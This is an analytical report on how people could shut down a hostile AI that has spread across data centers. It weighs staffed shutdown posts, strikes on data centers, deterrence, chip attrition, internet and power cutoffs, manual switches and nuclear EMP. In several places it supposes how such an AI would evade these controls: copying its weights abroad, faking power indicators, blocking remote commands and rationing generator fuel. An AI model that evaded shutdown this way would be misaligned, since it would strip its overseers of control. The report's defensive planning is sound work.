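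The main thing mobilization can contribute to an orderly shutdown is people. Orders sent over a network that the AI can read or alter are unreliable, so each site needs someone with the authority and training to act on orders that arrive by other means. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. Two posts at each of a thousand large sites would take about 10,000 people, most of whom the operators already employ. They would also need practice, a printed procedure, and local controls that work without the network. Governments could have this in place within months at little cost. The shutdown itself would be expensive because so many businesses depend on these sites.

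### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

If the owner refuses, or the AI's helpers hold the building, the only remaining option is force. In March 2026 Iran attacked data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing campaign against Iran. This was the first well-documented military attack on large commercial data centers.

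*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires. It advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Cloud companies design for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power failure. The attack defeated this arrangement by affecting several zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones and that one zone in Bahrain was impaired. Backups in a neighbouring zone did not help when both zones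 were down. Customers were responsible for arranging backups farther away, and many had not.

The failures affected AWS's basic services, including rented computing, file storage and databases. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported significant outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, an app millions of UAE residents use for rides and food deliveries, went down. Government agencies, hospitals and banks that had to keep their data inside the country were in the worst position, because they could not lawfully move to a working region abroad and had to wait.

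Chan, writing for the Associated Press on March 3, called the disruption localized and limited, but six weeks later Christian, an analyst at the telecoms research company TeleGeography, described widespread regional and global disruption. Christian had more time to learn what had failed, but every affected business he names is in the Gulf. The disruption seems to have been severe in the region and minor elsewhere.

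Drones hit Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike, in early April, put several zones completely out of service. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes the sites during the truce that followed. Fire, shock waves and flooding had added to the original damage, and cooling equipment had failed. Amazon had stopped billing customers in the UAE region and expected to need "several months" to restore normal service. A worldwide chip shortage threatened to delay replacements. Even so, some customers' work was still running normally there after a month of intermittent attacks.

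Force can clearly take a data center out of use for months, but it did the most harm to ordinary customers who had kept everything in one place. Those with copies abroad could move and carry on. A hostile AI would probably be in the same position as the customers with copies, because it would have had good reason to copy itself elsewhere in advance and no data-protection law would have stopped it. The people who lost access to banking and food deliveries would be on the defenders' side.

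Iran was not trying to stop a computer program, and a defender who simultaneously struck every site an AI was using might do better. That would require a complete list of the sites, and a defender who had one could usually send the owners' technicians to shut them down instead.

### Sabotage as a threat

The threat of force might also be enough to stop an AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to building a superintelligent AI would frighten its rivals, because it might gain lasting dominance over them or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The rivals would want to stop the project, and AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

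The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any attempt to race ahead. The responses would escalate in steps from spying to covert interference to open attacks on data centers. The authors believe something like this already describes relations between the major powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on what each step means, put large data centers far from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

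The argument holds only if rivals notice that a project is approaching the dangerous point, roughly agree on where that point is, and can do lasting damage to the project. The sabotaged state must also not respond by starting a war.

Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first of these in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Foreign intelligence services can count chips and watch buildings go up, but they could easily miss an advance that came from better algorithms. They might act too late, or misread a harmless project and sabotage it. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford are similarly sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress is gradual and offers no obvious line to defend.

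Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Leaders may hold back because they think sabotage is fairly likely, even if they aren't certain. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about observation, but it doesn't settle whether the damage would last. The Amazon strikes suggest that a large, visible attack delays the target by only months, at least where it has working sites elsewhere.

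The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a hostile AI from being built, and it would do little against one that already existed. It is aimed at governments and companies, which have budgets and cities to lose. Once an AI had copied itself outside the project, destroying the data center where it was trained would hurt its former owners without affecting the copies. If the proposal has a role in a defensive mobilization, that role would come in the years beforehand.

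### What destruction leaves untouched

Destroying machines does not destroy copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, and those copies are easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about one terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A bombing campaign could not destroy every copy, so its realistic aim would be to deprive the copies of machines to run on.

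This makes the distribution of the machines important, and they are quite concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. As of early 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the shares are approximate, and the industry has grown enormously since.

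Concentration is a great help to an orderly shutdown. A few governments and a few dozen companies could switch off most of the world's AI computing if they agreed to. It helps much less if one of them refuses, because the remainder is still large. Epoch AI's data on chip sales, published in January 2026, put the world's stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as a unit of measurement.)

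Even if the defenders shut down or destroyed 99% of the chip stock, the AI could still have a workforce the size of a large city's. By Karnofsky's figure, one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14 operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15, so it could run about ten copies. The remaining 150,000 H100 equivalents could therefore run 1.5 million copies in theory. The true number would be lower, since chips rarely run at full speed and a large model has to be spread over several of them.

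Finding the last 1% would also be harder than finding the first 50%. Large data centers are easy to spot, but a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary office building, and gaming computers contain processors that can run smaller models.

### Chip plants, the slow lever

Closing the plants that make AI chips would be useless against an attack that lasts days or weeks. It would eventually stop the stock of chips from growing, but it would not affect the chips already in use. Deliveries would also continue for a time, because an advanced chip spends about three months in production and others are always waiting for packaging, assembly and shipment.

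Accidents show how long a plant stays closed. Recovery times vary from days to most of a year, depending on the damage.

**Loss of power.** A 13-minute power cut at a Japanese memory-chip plant in June 2019 disrupted output for about a month. During the winter storm of February 2021, chipmakers in Austin, Texas, had to stop production because the grid was short of electricity. Samsung's plant took about six weeks to return to nearly normal output, and Infineon expected to need until June.

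After the magnitude 7 earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours and nearly all of it within three days. The company had spent decades preparing for earthquakes. Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars, took much longer to recover from the March 2011 earthquake. Its Naka plant restarted partial production in June and did not regain its earlier capacity until about September, even though customers sent large numbers of their own workers to help.

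Wartime strikes provide little evidence of how long an attack would keep a chip plant shut. Ukrainian drones stopped production at Kremniy El, a Russian manufacturer of military microchips, in January 2025, but neither side has much reason to publish a candid account of the damage and repairs. The plant is also far less complex than one that makes AI chips. The time needed to build a new plant gives an upper limit on the outage. TSMC began work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

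The Texas and Naka figures come from companies that had a strong commercial reason to hurry and could call on suppliers worldwide. In a general emergency the same repairs would take longer, and the delay would hurt the defenders too. Chip plants also supply parts for hospital equipment, vehicles, radios and power controls, and if defenders had to replace infected computers as Gruetzemacher suggests, they would need those plants more than ever. Closing the AI chip lines by order and leaving the buildings intact would have almost the same effect on the AI as bombing the plants, and the defenders could use the plants afterwards.

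### How long the existing chips would last

Chips wear out, so a halt in production would eventually starve the AI of hardware. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N0(1 − f)^t

where N0 is the number at the start. Everything depends on *f*. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a useful measurement in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips and logged every failure over 54 days. Unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times, and Meta attributed 220 of those interruptions to faulty chips or to the memory attached to them. That is 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

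If 9% of the chips failed each year, half would still be working after 7.3 years. The table compares this failure rate with a lower one and a much higher one.

| Chips failing each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% (from Meta's data) | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 years |

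Meta's figure could be too high or too low. It counts interruptions, and a chip that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure under good maintenance is probably below 9%. The 3% row allows for that. But Meta had technicians on duty, reliable power and working air conditioning. An AI that had lost its human helpers would lose machines much faster, mostly because the cooling and power equipment around the chips would fail. Nobody has measured that rate, so the 30% row is only an illustration. The formula also assumes a constant rate, although old equipment tends to fail more often.

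Even in the row that is pessimistic for the AI, half its chips would take almost two years to fail. Better software could more than make up for the loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If an AI could keep up that pace by itself, it would get more total work out of its remaining chips each year, even if 30% of them failed annually.

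A production halt would still leave far less AI computing power than there would otherwise have been. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth would have continued without a halt, a stock that instead shrank by 9% in the first year would end the year at little more than a quarter of the size it would have reached, and the second year at about 8%. A halt therefore matters most in case (d), where an AI with its own factories is trying to outgrow the rest of the world, but it works only if the defenders can reach those factories.

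The same growth would help a measure governments could take before any emergency. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 AI chips that would run only with a regularly renewed licence. Existing chips would not have this feature, and at a 9% failure rate many would last a decade. But if every new chip had it and production kept growing at the present rate, the old ones would make up only about 8% of the world's AI computing power after two years. The mechanism would have to withstand an AI trying to break it, and every country that makes advanced chips would have to agree to build it in. Both conditions are hard to meet, and today's versions of the technology don't meet the first.

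## Cutting off the internet and electricity

Cutting off the electricity to an AI's chips would stop them at once, whereas waiting for them to wear out would take years. Cutting off their network would leave each site working alone. Either measure would leave the machines intact for people to use later. But hospitals, shops and governments depend on the same cables and power lines.

### How the internet carries traffic

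The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run separately by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others. When someone in Lyon opens a website stored in Chicago, the data crosses several of these networks in small packets. Each network uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to send neighbouring networks the addresses it can reach. If one route fails, the networks usually switch to another.

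The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people prefer into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. The root servers are at the top of this system and direct a query to whoever manages endings such as .org or .fr. Most queries never reach the root servers, because computers lower in the system keep copies of recent answers.

Many networks connect at internet exchange points, where they plug into shared equipment. Others use private links. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents.

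### Three ways to shut it down

Vermeer considered three approaches in examining whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own and at short notice. The shutdown would aim to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and to prevent existing copies from working together.

The first option is for the large backbone companies at the core of the internet to stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly everything would become unreachable, though some traffic would survive because smaller networks could still link up directly. The plan assumes that the US government could control almost all the backbone companies at once, though most are probably based abroad. It also assumes that the AI couldn't build its own routes through smaller networks, which Vermeer thinks is the least realistic part. The assumption about US control looks just as weak, because the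 government would need so much foreign cooperation that it wouldn't be acting alone.

Shutting down name lookup might be easier. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Websites and apps would stop working gradually as stored answers expired, and most lookups would fail after about a day. A smaller failure followed this pattern on May 5, 2026, when the registry for Germany's .de names published faulty security signatures. Millions of names became unreachable, but the network company Cloudflare noted that stored answers softened the effect. The weakest assumption behind this measure is that an AI needs names. It could keep its own list of numeric addresses, so the shutdown might well hurt the defenders more than the AI.

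Physical disconnection would be the most thorough approach and the hardest to carry out. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, more than 1,000 of which connect at least two networks. More than 600 undersea cables were also in use or planned in early 2025. Unplugging the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Traffic is concentrated enough that even a partial effort would slow the internet badly and might isolate whole regions. But private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to cut everything quickly enough to be useful. This approach assumes that an AI couldn't make do with the remaining connections, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

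All three approaches would contain the AI without removing it. Each copy could keep running on the machine it occupied, and people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to organise the work. Gruetzemacher thinks even a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI, although he expects the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere.

### How much connection an AI would need

The value of a partial shutdown depends on what the AI needs to send. Copying a trillion-parameter model means sending 8 × 10^12 bits (1 terabyte), which takes proportionally longer on a slower connection. Messages between copies are much smaller. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, which would total 700 megabytes if we assume an average of 10 kilobytes each.

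| Connection speed | Time to copy the model | Time to send 70,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast link between data centers) | 13 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 100 megabits per second (a good home or satellite connection) | 22 hours | 56 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 93 minutes |

Slowing the internet drastically would therefore almost stop a large model from spreading, but would do little to stop its copies from coordinating. Training a new model across distant sites would also become impractical. A shutdown would be most useful in the first hours, before the AI had copied itself widely. Smaller models would be harder to stop, since one a hundred times smaller would take less than a day to copy even over the slowest connection in the table.

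### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

Governments regularly shut down the internet in their own countries, but nobody has tried to shut down all of it. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the communications regulator ordered mobile operators to cut off internet access nationwide, Cloudflare reports. Iran went much further, cutting itself off for over two weeks in January, during mass protests, and again after the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. The second shutdown lasted until May 26.

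Iran is close to the easiest case for cutting off a country's internet, because nearly all its foreign traffic passes through gateways under state control, most of it through a single company. Even so, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that it took more than two hours on January 8 to bring traffic almost to a standstill. About 3% of the networks that researchers tested from abroad still responded, although some responses may have been measurement errors.

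The second shutdown was more complete. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of computers visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000. Many of those still visible belonged to infrastructure, such as the core of the mobile network and the state gateway itself. Others had never been behind the gateway, because their traffic ran through foreign networks.

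The study also shows how hard it is to check that a shutdown is working. Iran's gateway discarded traffic but kept announcing routes to most of the country's addresses, so anyone who monitored only the routes would have seen a healthy network. Cloudflare (2026) observed the same mismatch. After the internet came back, the scans showed 3.6 times as many computers as before January. Most of the extra three million or so did not exist, and equipment at the gateway was sending the replies attributed to them. Defenders fighting an AI would also have to expect false signals and need several independent ways to check whether a cutoff had held.

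Milder restrictions may hinder people more than the AI. In early January, before the full cutoff, connections in parts of Iran became slow and unreliable. Aceto and colleagues found that web traffic classed as human fell to about 35% of its peak, while the share from automated programs rose. They think people gave up on pages that wouldn't load, whereas programs were less affected.

Payments may also have continued. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity recovered from about 20% of its normal level to more than 75% during the second shutdown, while internet traffic stayed below 1%. This is a single news report, and its data don't show who made the transactions. But a payment takes very little data, so it would be risky to assume that a shutdown could stop an AI from paying its human helpers.

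The shutdown badly hurt ordinary people. The Los Angeles Times article *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) describes lost incomes, closed online businesses and families who could hardly speak to relatives abroad. At times, people in Tehran paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly 100 times the usual price. Some of the country's elite kept full access.

The monitoring group NetBlocks put the economic loss at about $1.8 billion after 48 days, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). That is about $38 million a day. NetBlocks calculates the loss from economic statistics rather than from companies' accounts. In simplified form, its method is

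loss = daily economic output × share that depends on the internet × days offline

Iran's output is roughly $400 billion a year, or $1.1 billion a day, so the NetBlocks estimate implies that the shutdown cut output by about 3.5%. Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* gives a much lower estimate, just over $6 million a day, without explaining how it was calculated. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Iran was also at war and nobody can cleanly separate the shutdown's damage from the war's.

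A richer country would lose far more. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, and official statistics attribute about 10% of that to the digital economy, so the same formula gives a loss of around $8 billion a day. That is probably too low, because it leaves out losses at factories and shops that use the internet for orders and payments.

Iran's internet traffic had recovered to only about 60% of its early January level by May 28, according to Filterwatch (2026), which monitors the country's internet controls. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) reports that web traffic later climbed to 90% of its earlier level and then settled at 59%. Much of the gap reflects continuing censorship, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a government could fully restore traffic if it wanted to.

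### Cutting power to a site, a region or a country

Electricity seems a better target, because an AI can work without a network but not without power. Vermeer suggests that authorities who knew where the AI was might cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region before considering a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that shutting down an AI that runs only in data centers is technically fairly straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, they aren't sure that cutting parts of the grid would work, and they list it as a subject for further research.

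| Where the power goes off | What the AI loses | What might keep running | Who else loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | All its compute there, once backup power is off too | Copies at other sites | The site's customers lose their services, but nearby homes keep their power |
| A region | Most ordinary computers, and data centers as their fuel runs out | Sites with fuel or their own power plants, and everything outside the region | Everyone in the region |
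| A country | Most of its compute there, after days or weeks | The same kinds of sites, plus copies abroad | The whole population |

Larger cuts are much less precise. If an AI occupies one data center in a region of five million people, cutting off the region harms all of them, and the data center may keep running for days. A national cut makes sense only if the AI is in so many places that nobody can list them, and even then it would leave the copies in other countries running.

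### How long a data center can run without the grid

Owners design data centers to outlast most power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries take over immediately and typically last 5 to 15 minutes, which is enough time for diesel generators to start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site for its higher ratings. Many operators keep enough for one to three days and have contracts for further deliveries.

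AI data centers vary more. Training can pause and resume, so some operators save money by installing fewer backup generators for training machines. Others have built gas-fired power plants on site to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. These plants can run as long as gas keeps arriving, but a regional blackout may interrupt the gas too. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down equipment in the gas fields and left power stations short of fuel.

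Diesel is easier to control. A site that uses 100 megawatts needs 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, and a large generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about 650,000 litres a day, or 20 road tankers. A one-gigawatt site would need about 200 tankers a day, too many to deliver unnoticed. If a large site had already lost grid power, stopping the tankers would shut it down within days without cutting power to any homes.

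The AI might make its fuel last much longer by using less power. If a site has enough fuel for *T* days at full load and runs at a fraction *f* of that load, the fuel lasts up to

T / f

An AI in control of a data center could make the generator fuel last longer by switching off everyone else's work and keeping its own going. At 5% of full load, two days' worth of fuel could last up to 40 days, though the real figure would be lower because cooling and other equipment use some power even when most of the chips are idle. Defenders who waited for the tanks to run dry might wait for weeks, so somebody would have to go to the site and stop the generators.

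Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* (2025) cites the April 28, 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal as clear evidence that the internet depends on the grid. Internet traffic fell by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal within five hours, but most large data centers kept running on generators. People lost their connections because home routers had no power and mobile masts have only small batteries. If defenders cut power to a region to stop an AI, they might lose their own communications days before the AI lost its computers.

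Restoring power to Spain took until the next morning, with help from the French and Moroccan grids. If many countries shut down together, none could count on its neighbours. Each would need a black start, which means restarting its grid without outside supply, using power stations that can start by themselves.

### What to build beforehand

Most of the useful equipment is ordinary, and much of it already exists. Grid operators can disconnect large customers, and Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them during a power shortage. That helps keep homes supplied, but it wouldn't stop an AI. The operator sends the command remotely, so an intruder might be able to block it, and even if the command got through, the data center would switch to its generators.

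A disconnection point meant for use against an AI would need to cut the grid supply, the backup power and the outside network connections of one site, without affecting lighting, fire protection or the neighbours' electricity. Staff should be able to operate it by hand. They also need gauges and indicator lights that don't run through the building's software, because the AI could make a computer screen show that the power was off when it was still on.

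Governments would have to install these points well in advance, since utilities have recently waited two years or more for some high-voltage equipment. Adapting existing switches and designing the rest into new data centers would be quicker. New data centers are being built fast enough that this would soon cover much of the world's compute.

This work would also require many trained people. The roughly 10,000 people staffing the shutdown posts at a thousand large data centers could also disconnect the power there. Staffing two posts at each of 1,500 exchange points would take another 15,000 people, and more where an exchange point occupies several buildings. The crews need to practice both disconnecting and reconnecting, and they need spare cables and printed labels to reconnect everything correctly.

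Operators would want to know in advance who could order a shutdown, which services would be cut off last and who would pay for the damage. Without an agreement, a technician might reasonably refuse to disconnect a hospital's supplier on a stranger's word. Fuel deliveries would need agreements too, because one company may supply diesel to both data centers and hospitals.

Other states would have to take part. It would help if governments agreed to disconnect large AI sites at the same time, warned each other before closing cables, and kept some power stations ready to help restart neighbouring grids. A country that closes its borders to internet traffic separates the AI copies inside from those outside, but the ones inside can still reach one another over domestic networks. The country would therefore have to divide its own network too, preferably into regions that could each keep basic services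 running.

Iran could shut down its internet quickly because it had spent years building central gateways and a domestic network under state control. A democracy that built the same system to defend itself against AI would also give every future government a tool for silencing protests. Disconnection points at data centers carry much less of this risk, since closing them doesn't stop citizens from talking to each other. They are also far more precise, which is a good reason to build them first and treat a national internet shutdown as a last resort.

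### A switch that software cannot override

Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution have a rapid shutdown that people control physically and that nobody could bypass by hacking alone. Restarting would require two people, each proving their identity in several ways on site. He argues that designers don't have to outsmart a very capable AI if they build on physical limits that it can't get around. For example, software can't close a switch that has to be moved by hand.

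The proposal addresses a weakness that hackers have already exploited. In December 2015, they took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. An AI with such access could also keep power flowing to its own data centers when the operators wanted to cut it off.

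The objection is that any switch that can turn off a country's electricity is itself a target. A terrorist, a foreign government or a helper working for the AI could cause a blackout by reaching the switch or deceiving its operator, without having to defeat the control system. A blackout might even help the AI if its own sites had fuel and the people hunting for it did not. The two-person rule for restarting would then make matters worse by slowing recovery from a false alarm.

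Gruetzemacher also recommends that automatic circuit breakers fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. This is a sensible default for a data center, but on a national grid it would let someone cause a blackout just by damaging the safety mechanism. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

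Requiring two people to start a shutdown as well would make sabotage harder but add some delay. The location of the switches matters even more. Suppose a thousand data centers each have a switch with a 0.1% chance per year of being used wrongly. On average, one site a year would be shut down without good reason, which is expensive but bearable. A single national switch with the same 0.1% chance would be used wrongly far less often, but each mistake would black out the whole country. The case for physical switches is therefore strong at large data centers and any power plants built to supply them. At ordinary power stations, it makes more sense to strengthen the manual controls crews already have than to add a master switch.

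## Using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against electronics

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage electronics across a whole region at once, without anyone having to find the AI or reach the machines it runs on. The explosion causes a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of radio energy followed by slow currents in the ground. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, radiation from an explosion at that height doesn't directly harm the people below. Vermeer examines the pulse as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity, and he doubts it would be workable.

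### The three parts of the pulse

The explosion sends out gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but carry more energy. In the upper atmosphere they knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. So many electrons turn almost at once that together they give off a very strong radio pulse, which engineers call E1. E1 often peaks within a few nanoseconds and lasts about a microsecond (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010, *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*). A bigger bomb doesn't make the pulse much stronger, because the gamma rays also make the air conduct electricity, which limits the field to about 50,000 volts per metre.

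E2 follows and resembles the field near a lightning strike. It comes mostly from gamma rays scattered by the air. E3 is much slower. The bomb's hot, electrically charged debris pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and then heated air rises through the upper atmosphere and disturbs the field again. The changing field drives currents through the ground and long power lines, much as a solar storm does.

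The values below come from EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which American electricity companies support.

| Part | Strongest field | Duration | Equipment most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 50,000 volts per metre | About a microsecond | Electronics, especially on long cables |
| E2 | About 100 volts per metre | Up to 10 milliseconds | Little, if lightning protection still works |
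| E3 | Tens of volts per kilometre | A second to several minutes | High-voltage transformers and the grids they serve |

The voltage across a wire is roughly the field multiplied by the wire's length:

V = E × L

At 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy a small electronic component attached to it. An E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre puts less than a thousandth of a volt across the same wire, but 3,500 volts along a 100-kilometre power line. The line itself can take that easily. The trouble is that the voltage drives a nearly steady current, while transformers need one that alternates. Their iron cores saturate, they waste power and heat up, and the voltage of the whole grid may collapse. (The formula overstates E1 on long lines, because the pulse is too short to act on the whole line at once.)

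### What failed in 1962

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Honolulu, about 1,400 km away, some 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms rang, and a telephone link to Kauai failed, but most of the city's lights stayed on. C.N. Vittitoe of Sandia Laboratories concluded that the pulse caused the streetlight failures, but that the voltages were only just high enough to blow the fuses.

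The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan are more informative, because they took place above land with long telephone and power lines. Two very small explosions in 1961 apparently had little effect. A much larger one on October 22, 1962 blew the fuses along a 570 km telephone line. The slow E3 currents also entered a buried power cable about 1,000 km long, and protective equipment shut the cable down. Soviet scientists also blamed the test for a fire at a power station in Karaganda, though their accounts appeared only decades later.

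Nobody has repeated these experiments since a treaty ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere and in space in 1963. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms* notes that even in 1962 the teams had trouble recording the signal, because they had no adequate theory of what to expect. Electronics have also changed. The Space Review estimates that modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than the equipment of the early 1960s. But many modern devices have built-in protection against static electricity, and Vermeer expects this to help, though how much is hard to predict. The effects on streetlights and telephone fuses are therefore a poor guide to how a server would fare.

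### Why a computing hall may survive

Vermeer's 500 volts across one centimetre assumes that nothing stands between the wire and the sky. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB):

dB = 20 × log10(field outside / field inside)

A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 dB of shielding, which cuts the field tenfold. A field of 50,000 volts per metre outside falls to 5,000 inside, and one of 500 falls to 50. Concrete and masonry provide less shielding, but still a significant amount.

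Large data centers are more like that building than like a house. Most have few windows, their servers stand in metal racks, and much of their data travels through optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity. Surges could still enter through power lines and other metal cables, and surge protectors might not stop all of them. The damage to each machine would depend on the length and direction of its wires and on whether it was running when the pulse arrived.

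Power lines are exposed to all three parts of the pulse and can't be sheltered inside buildings. Most likely, then, many of the AI's chips would survive while the grid around them failed. Data centers would keep running on their generators if the generators' electronic controls also survived. Utilities could cause the same outage by disconnecting the region, and they could reconnect it later.

### How much ground one explosion covers

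E1 reaches everything within sight of the explosion. For an explosion 400 km up, the height of Starfish Prime, that is a circle about 2,200 km in radius. But the field weakens with distance and also depends on the angle between the line of sight and the Earth's magnetic field, so most of the circle receives far less than the peak. Lower explosions can produce stronger fields but reach less ground.

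Vermeer estimates that an explosion low enough to reach the peak field would affect more than a million square kilometres, most of it at less than half the peak strength. Fields above 75% of the peak would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the area of South Korea. If each explosion covers an area *a*, the number needed to cover a fraction *f* of the world's land area *A* is

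N = f × A / a

The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If each explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres, covering 10% of that land would take 0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions. Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100. These numbers are rough because he read the area per explosion off a chart in Savage and colleagues. Fewer explosions would be needed if weaker fields did enough damage.

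They would also fall if the defenders aimed only at known data centers. But an AI with copies in many countries could be running anywhere on land, and by the same formula, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500 explosions.

The defenders also could not set off all the explosions at once. Each one ionises the upper atmosphere and interferes with the next pulse, so they would have to wait between explosions, and nobody knows for how long. An AI that survived the first few might use the time to have machines elsewhere switched off and unplugged. Radiation from Starfish Prime crippled several satellites, so a hundred or more such explosions would probably also ruin many that people would need for communication afterwards.

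### The dispute over the power grid

EPRI spent three years studying what one explosion would do to American power lines, with support from more than 60 utilities, and published its results in April 2019. Its engineers sent pulses of up to 80,000 volts into digital protective relays, small computers that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong, and found malfunctions at 15,000 volts and above. EPRI estimated that E1 could damage or disrupt a relay at about 5% of the line terminals in one of the country's large grids, or 15% if the field was stronger. E3 alone could black out several states but would not immediately destroy large numbers of transformers. EPRI was more worried about the two together, because damaged electronics would slow the recovery.

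Much more alarming claims were already circulating, largely from people connected with the EMP Commission, which Congress created to study the threat. In 2017 its former chairman and chief of staff warned that an attack could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year, mainly because food, water and medicine would run out during a very long blackout. Utility Dive quotes Randy Horton, who led EPRI's work, as saying his research "didn't show that". But he also said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that EPRI had studied only the transmission system, and that a real pulse "would hit everything".

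The most detailed criticism is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). The task force, which brings together more than 360 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry, recommends that governments rely on the EMP Commission's reports rather than EPRI's.

| | EPRI (2019) | EMP Commission and task force |
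|---|---|---|
| Voltage at which relays begin to fail | 15,000 volts | 3,000–5,000 volts |
| Peak E3 field | About 35 volts per kilometre | 85 volts per kilometre |
| Basis for the E3 field | A computer model from Los Alamos National Laboratory | Data from the Soviet tests |
| Number of explosions | One | Possibly several |
| Parts of the grid | Transmission lines and substations | Power stations and local networks too |

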